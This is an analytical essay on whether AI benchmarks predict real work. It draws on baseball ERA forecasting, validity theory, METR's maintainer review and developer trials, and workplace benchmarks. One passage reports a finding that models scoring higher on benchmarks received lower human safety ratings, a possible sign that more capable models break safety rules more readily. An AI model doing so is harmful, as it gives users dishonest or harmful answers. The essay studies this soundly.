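A pitcher's earned run average (ERA) is the number of runs he allows per nine innings, excluding runs that score because of fielders' errors. A measure built only from strikeouts, walks and home runs usually predicts next year's ERA better than this year's ERA does, even though it ignores most of the hits that lead to runs. Similarly, a benchmark could in principle predict how well a model will do a company's work better than a short trial of that work would. Few studies have checked whether existing benchmarks do.

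### Forecasting a pitcher's runs

Before McCracken published his finding that pitchers have little control over hits on balls in play, he tested whether removing luck from a pitcher's record helps predict his future ERA. *Defense Independent Pitching (DIPs vs. ERA)* (1999) covers 400 cases from 1993 to 1998 in which a pitcher threw at least 100 innings two years in a row. McCracken kept each pitcher's own strikeouts, walks and home runs, replaced his other results with his team's averages, and converted the total into an estimated ERA. The estimate had a correlation of .500 with the pitcher's real ERA the following year, compared with .387 for his past ERA. The difference was larger among the pitchers with the lightest workloads (.402 compared with .178), because luck makes up more of a small sample.

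The usual version today is fielding independent pitching (FIP):

FIP = (13 × home runs + 3 × (walks + hit batters) − 2 × strikeouts) / innings + constant

The constant, about 3.1, makes the league's average FIP equal to its average ERA. A pitcher with 20 home runs, a total of 50 walks and hit batters, and 180 strikeouts in 180 innings has a FIP of 50/180 + 3.1, or about 3.4.

Analysts have since refined FIP. Expected FIP (xFIP) replaces a pitcher's home runs with the number an average pitcher would allow on as many fly balls. Skill-interactive ERA (SIERA) also accounts for how strikeouts, walks and fly balls affect one another. FanGraphs' *Are Pitching Projections Better Than ERA Estimators?* compared these measures on 1,576 pairs of seasons, and Pitcher List did so for 2017 and 2018. The table gives each measure's correlation with the next year's ERA.

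| Seasons | Source | Past ERA | FIP or McCracken's estimate | xFIP | SIERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1998 | McCracken | .39 | .50 | – | – |
| 2006–2011 | FanGraphs | .33 | .36 | .38 | .43 |
| 2017–2018 | Pitcher List | .34 | .31 | .38 | .42 |

FIP's advantage is small in the later data. Past ERA did slightly better than FIP in 2017–2018, and it also did better from 2010 to 2011, by .424 to .402. SIERA came out ahead in both later studies, though its inventor, Matt Swartz, wrote the FanGraphs study. Piette and colleagues found that FIP separated true differences from luck better than ERA did for starting pitchers, but worse for relievers.

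A measure that describes the past well may predict the future poorly. In FanGraphs' *ERA Estimators, Pt. I*, FIP had a correlation of .79 with ERA in the same season and .37 with ERA in the next. xFIP had a lower correlation with ERA in the same season (.66) but a higher one with ERA in the next (.42). The home runs a pitcher gives up help to explain the runs he has already allowed, but many of them came from luck that won't recur.

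### Three kinds of validity

Psychologists usually measure predictive validity by the correlation between a score and the later outcome it should predict, called the criterion. Content validity is how well a test's items cover the work it is meant to represent, which experts judge by comparing the items with the job. Construct validity is whether the score reflects the ability in the test's name, such as reasoning. Showing this takes several kinds of evidence, for example that the score agrees with other measures of reasoning and doesn't depend on the answer format.

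A test can predict performance in a job without resembling the work. Chemistry questions contain no legal work, but they may still predict which models draft better contracts, because developers tend to improve chemistry and drafting skills together. A test using fifteen real contracts from a law firm would resemble the job much more closely, but its scores would be too noisy to predict much.

Strictly, a predictive study records the scores first and measures the outcome later. If researchers collect both at once, they are studying concurrent validity. Most of the AI studies below are of this second kind, which is weaker because someone who has 50 benchmarks and already knows the outcomes can always find a few benchmarks that happen to fit.

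### The limit that noise sets

Even a benchmark that measures exactly the right ability can't predict an outcome perfectly, because both figures include luck. Let X be the benchmark score and Y the outcome, each the sum of a true value and a random error. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true values, they add nothing to the covariance:

covariance(X, Y) = covariance(true X, true Y)

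A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. The errors leave the top of this fraction alone but make the observed standard deviations larger than the true ones. Reliability is true variance over observed variance, so each standard deviation shrinks the correlation by the square root of a reliability:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

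The invented benchmark has a reliability of .625. Suppose a company records each model's success on enough jobs to give the outcome a reliability of .6, and that the true correlation between the ability the benchmark measures and ability on the job is .8. The observed correlation should be .8 × √(.625 × .6), or .49. The benchmark would account for 24% of the variance in the outcomes, and it would put about two-thirds of pairs of models in the same order as the company's records.

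With unlimited questions, the correlation would rise only to .62, because the company's records would still be noisy. A low correlation in such a study may therefore be due more to the outcome data than to the benchmark. In 1904, Spearman used the same formula to estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root. This is risky with few models. If the observed correlation across 20 models is .49, the 95% interval runs from about .06 to .77, and dividing the upper limit by .61 gives an impossible correlation of 1.26.

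The formula accounts only for random error. If the same AI grader scores both the benchmark and the company's jobs, its biases will shift both results in the same direction and make the correlation too high.

The formula also explains the result for pitchers. According to FanGraphs' *Basic Pitching Metric Correlation 1955-2012, 2002-2012*, FIP's correlation from one year to the next was .620, while ERA's was only .409. If we treat these as reliabilities, FIP's correlation with the next year's ERA should be √(.620 × .409), or .50, times the true correlation between the two statistics. FIP therefore predicts the next year's ERA better than past ERA does whenever the true correlation is above .81. FIP leaves out some real skill at preventing hits, but much more luck.

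More repeatable measures do not always forecast much better, though. Baseball Prospectus compared FIP with the 2016 version of its Deserved Run Average (DRA). DRA's year-to-year correlation was .50, against .38 for FIP. By the formula, that should have raised the correlation with the next year's runs from .31 to about .36, but it rose only to .33. DRA was therefore steadier partly because it tracked something slightly further from runs.

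A company can use the same reasoning to choose between a public benchmark and a pilot on its own tasks. Suppose the pilot has the same regression constant as the invented benchmark, 60 tasks. The squared correlation between the benchmark and true performance at the company is .8² × .625, or .40. For a pilot of n tasks, it is n/(n + 60), which reaches .40 at 40 tasks. The pilot would therefore need more than 40 tasks to predict the company's later work better than the 100-question benchmark does.

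However, few companies choose among all 20 models. If a company considers only the top quarter of a large group, the standard deviation of those models' scores is about half that of the whole group, and this range restriction lowers the correlation from .49 to about .27. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .49, a study would need about 30 models. For a correlation of .27 it would need about 105, which is more than the number of leading models that exist.

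### Preferences, other benchmarks and hidden tasks

The largest comparison of benchmark scores with human preferences covers only four models, all versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) tested these models on 160 benchmarks, then had 2,104 people compare the models' answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The comparisons covered 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations, and at least three people rated each one on a scale from 1 to 7.

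Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most of the human ratings. However, ratings for language assistance and open question answering had little relation to benchmark scores, and ratings for safety and for resisting prompts that invite dishonest or harmful answers tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that safety benchmarks may not be very good.

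The many raters made each model's rating precise, but each correlation is still based on only four models, so it must exceed .95 to be statistically significant. Two random rankings of four models agree perfectly once in 24 times, so about 370 of the study's 8,800 pairs of a benchmark and a human rating would agree perfectly by chance. The four models also differ mainly in size, and any two scores that improve with size will correlate. The correlations are therefore little help to a buyer comparing two models of similar size from different companies.

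Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted each model's human ratings from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to the other three. The predictions were close, but the formula used about 150 benchmark scores and was fitted to only three models, so countless formulas would have fitted those three perfectly. The researchers warn against reading too much into the result.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) covers many more models but uses a weaker criterion, scores on other benchmarks. Its data are answers from 65 models to 109,564 questions in 163 tasks. Its adaptive test uses a version of item response theory that estimates one general ability and several narrower ones for each model. After 16 questions, the test predicted a model's scores on 112 tasks the model hadn't tried, with an average error below 7 percentage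 points. When the test also took into account how much text each question required, the total a model had to read and write fell by about 85%, from 141,000 tokens (word fragments) to 22,000.

This saves work for anyone who would otherwise run all those benchmarks. But the tasks were new only to the model under test, because the method had already estimated how hard the questions were from 55 other models. The main analysis also left out reasoning models. More importantly, the predictions work because the benchmarks overlap, and that overlap may not extend to paid work.

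An agent's performance on one set of tasks can be a poor predictor of its performance even on other tasks of the same kind. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers ranked entries on a public leaderboard and again on hidden tasks. In the planning track, the rank correlation between the two was .69 across 20 teams. In the execution track, it was −.13 across 13 teams, with a 95% interval from −.64 to .45, so the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to moderately positive.

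Patel and colleagues argue that leaderboards should rank agents by how well their results carry over to new conditions. They propose three increasingly severe tests: hidden tasks of the same kind, a different type of equipment, and the same requests in different words. On the third, they cite a study in which an agent's success rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when the requests were as vague as a real operator's might be.

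They also say in advance what would refute them, which is rare. One condition is that rankings on the old and new tasks correlate at .85 or higher in at least two of the three tests. But noise alone could keep the correlation below .85, as it would between two editions of the invented benchmark. Someone would have to estimate the reliability of both rankings before treating a correlation of .69 as a failure to generalise. The 20 teams had only eight different public planning scores, so that ranking can't have been very precise.

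Patel and colleagues acknowledge in their position paper that they have no data on what happens after deployment, such as how often operators overrule an agent or how many false alarms it raises. Good results on all three tests would show that a ranking carries over to other test tasks, but not that it carries over to a factory.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

METR (2026) checked whether maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into a software project, would accept AI-written patches that pass the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three of the benchmark's 12 projects, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

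The maintainers' decisions were noisy too. They accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously adopted. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points lower on average than test scores. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

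Because the 68% is based on only 47 patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. With those limits, the average gap would be between about 15 and 29 points, so the main finding still holds. METR also warns that the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it.

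Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others because of poor style. Models with similar test results can differ in how often their patches have these problems. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than the Claude models'.

This is direct evidence about validity because it compares a benchmark's results with the decisions they are supposed to represent. It shows that a score of 60% doesn't mean maintainers would accept 60% of a model's repairs. It covers only five models, four of them from Anthropic, so it can't show how well the benchmark ranks models by acceptance. The newest of the five came out in 2025, and OpenAI has since stopped recommending the benchmark for leading models.

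Newer benchmarks try to include maintainers' judgment in the score. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that graders check each patch against hidden tests and a list of the maintainer's requirements, including the project's conventions. A patch that passes every test can still lose points for clumsy code.

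Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from October, has larger tasks and stricter requirements. On average, its model solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. A patch that fails an essential requirement scores zero. Cognition lists six models' scores on both versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
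| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the new version. The top two models in the table kept their places, but SWE-2 fell from third to last, and the rank correlation between the two columns is .66. A buyer who had chosen SWE-2 over Grok 4.7 based on the old version would have reason to reconsider. The table doesn't show which version better predicts maintainers' merge decisions, because the score measures agreement with requirements written in advance. Testing that would require real merge decisions on the same models' patches.

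### Benchmarks made from paid work

Other benchmarks take their tasks directly from paid work. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's document or spreadsheet with one by an experienced colleague, without knowing which is which. When GDPval launched in September 2025, the best model won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched a month later, gives agents 240 complete freelance projects, such as animations and architectural plans. Its graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

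Newer models have since beaten both records, but the two launch results would have given estimates nearly twenty times apart for the share of office work that AI could do. The freelance projects were longer and involved more kinds of files, and satisfying a client with a whole project is harder than matching a colleague on one document. Both benchmarks have better content validity than an exam, but each covers a different part of working life. Neither headline score shows whether a company that switched to a higher-scoring model would get more done. METR suspects that the gap it found on SWE-bench Verified also exists on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis.

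### What happens when people use the models

Most workplace trials of AI measure something different from what benchmarks measure, although people often cite them as proof that benchmarks mislead. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced open-source developers. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%), although the developers believed it had made them faster. Leading models at the time could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified.

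METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the new ones (METR, 2026). Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and those were presumably the tasks where AI helped most. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

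These trials compare work with AI to work without it. To test a benchmark's validity, METR would have had to randomly assign models with different scores and see whether the higher-scoring ones saved more time. A benchmark's ranking could be valid even if every model slowed people down, since the best model could still have caused the smallest delay. The trials do refute the assumption that a model able to solve half of a set of repairs on its own must speed up an expert who already knows the code.

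Surveys are cheaper than trials but less trustworthy. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. The first figure covers the same months in which the trial found a slowdown. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the people and the measures were different, and a developer can produce more value by choosing different tasks. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

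Studies of whole projects or firms are even further from testing benchmarks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Some of the extra activity may be padding, as when a developer splits one change into three. But the gap could be this large even if every line of code were good. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. If planning, review and testing take as long as before, each release takes 0.36/2.8 + 0.64, or 77% of the old time, so the team can make 30% more releases. A better coding model would hardly help such a team, even if a benchmark had correctly identified it as better.

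### Compass or certificate

The dispute over whether benchmarks are useful is partly about two different decisions. Koyejo's essay *Compass and certificate* distinguishes using a benchmark to find a direction from using it to certify that a system is ready. The essay draws on *More than Marketing?* (2025), an interview study of people who had used benchmarks or decided against them. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. Academics generally found public benchmarks good enough for tracking research progress, but people working on products and policy often judged them inadequate for important decisions. Some said the same about benchmarks their own organisations had built.

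Even a benchmark that is only a rough guide to real work can be very useful when the alternative is guessing. On the invented benchmark, the correlation between scores and true performance at the company's jobs is .8 × √.625, or .63. Picking the top scorer from 20 models would therefore capture about 63% of the gain that a company would get from knowing the best model for certain. The scores can be too high or too low and still be useful if they rank the models well. Koyejo cites the ImageNet retest, in which scores fell but the order held, as evidence that "a benchmark can be a bad thermometer and a good compass". A developer who follows a misleading score usually wastes some training time and can try again.

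Critics reply that many decisions depend on a model's absolute level of performance. If every model succeeded at work half as often as its score suggested, the correlation would be unchanged, but a hospital that relied on the score would be badly misled. Koyejo adds that the people harmed by such a mistake often had no say in the decision. A company can run a pilot before it commits, but a regulator often needs evidence before a system is in use. Developers will also train toward whatever threshold the regulator sets.

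Patel and colleagues go further and doubt that a single score can give even general guidance, because it hides trade-offs. In one small study they describe, an agent with a slow way of looking up information was about 90% accurate but took roughly two minutes per request. A faster version answered in 9 to 20 seconds but was only 50% to 68% accurate. A technician beside a stopped machine might reasonably prefer the faster version, while an engineer writing a monthly report might prefer the more accurate one.

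Bean and colleagues found unclear definitions that undermine the use of many benchmarks as certificates. Their 29 expert reviewers also found that only 16% of the 445 benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, so readers of most of the papers could not tell whether even the ranking of the models was dependable.

On the present evidence, the defenders are right about large differences. A model that is far ahead on many benchmarks will probably do most jobs better than one far behind, which is useful for a buyer to know. The defenders have little direct evidence that the ranking of closely matched models carries over to work. The critics are right that a score alone can't justify a claim about how often a system will succeed or fail in use. METR's comparison with maintainers is the clearest example, and it took a few hundred reviews, which suggests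 that evidence of this kind is feasible to collect.

### A study that could settle a case

A single study could settle whether a particular benchmark predicts performance in a particular kind of work, but not whether benchmarks in general do. For example, a large software company might want to know whether a coding benchmark predicts which models' changes its reviewers will accept.

The researchers would first record every model's score, with the exact version and harness, and publish a forecast of each model's acceptance rate. They would name the main outcome, for example the share of changes that reviewers accept within 30 days and nobody has to undo within the next 90. Fixing these choices in advance would stop anyone from picking whichever benchmark or outcome happened to fit.

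The company would then assign its ordinary tasks to the models at random, so that no model got the easy ones. Reviewers wouldn't know which model had written a change, and the models could revise their work in response to comments, as they would in normal use. With a regression constant of 60, each model would need 90 tasks to give the outcome a reliability of .6. Thirty models would need 2,700 tasks, about nine times the number of patches METR's maintainers reviewed. Many of the models would come from the same few developers, so the researchers should also check whether the benchmark predicts differences among models from the same developer.

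This would test the benchmark across a wide range of models. To choose between two leading models, the company would do better to give both the same tasks and compare their acceptance rates. If the rates differed by 5 percentage points, the company would need roughly 750 shared tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The benchmark should also have to beat simple rules, such as buying the newest or most expensive model. Baseball forecasters use a deliberately simple system called Marcel as such a baseline. In the FanGraphs data for 2006 to 2011, two more elaborate systems, PECOTA and ZiPS, ranked pitchers better than Marcel did, but their ERA forecasts missed by slightly more on average. Marcel assumed that every pitcher was closer to average than his past results suggested. A study of models should likewise report the correlation, which shows how well the benchmark ranks them,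 and the typical error in the forecast acceptance rates. If a benchmark ranked models well but forecast their acceptance rates poorly, the company could use it to choose a model but not to decide how much review the model's work needs.

By the time the last outcomes arrived, the company would probably be considering newer models. The researchers could apply the forecasting formula unchanged to those models before anyone at the company had used them. If developers had meanwhile trained toward the benchmark, its scores would rise faster than the acceptance rates, and the formula's forecasts would become too high.
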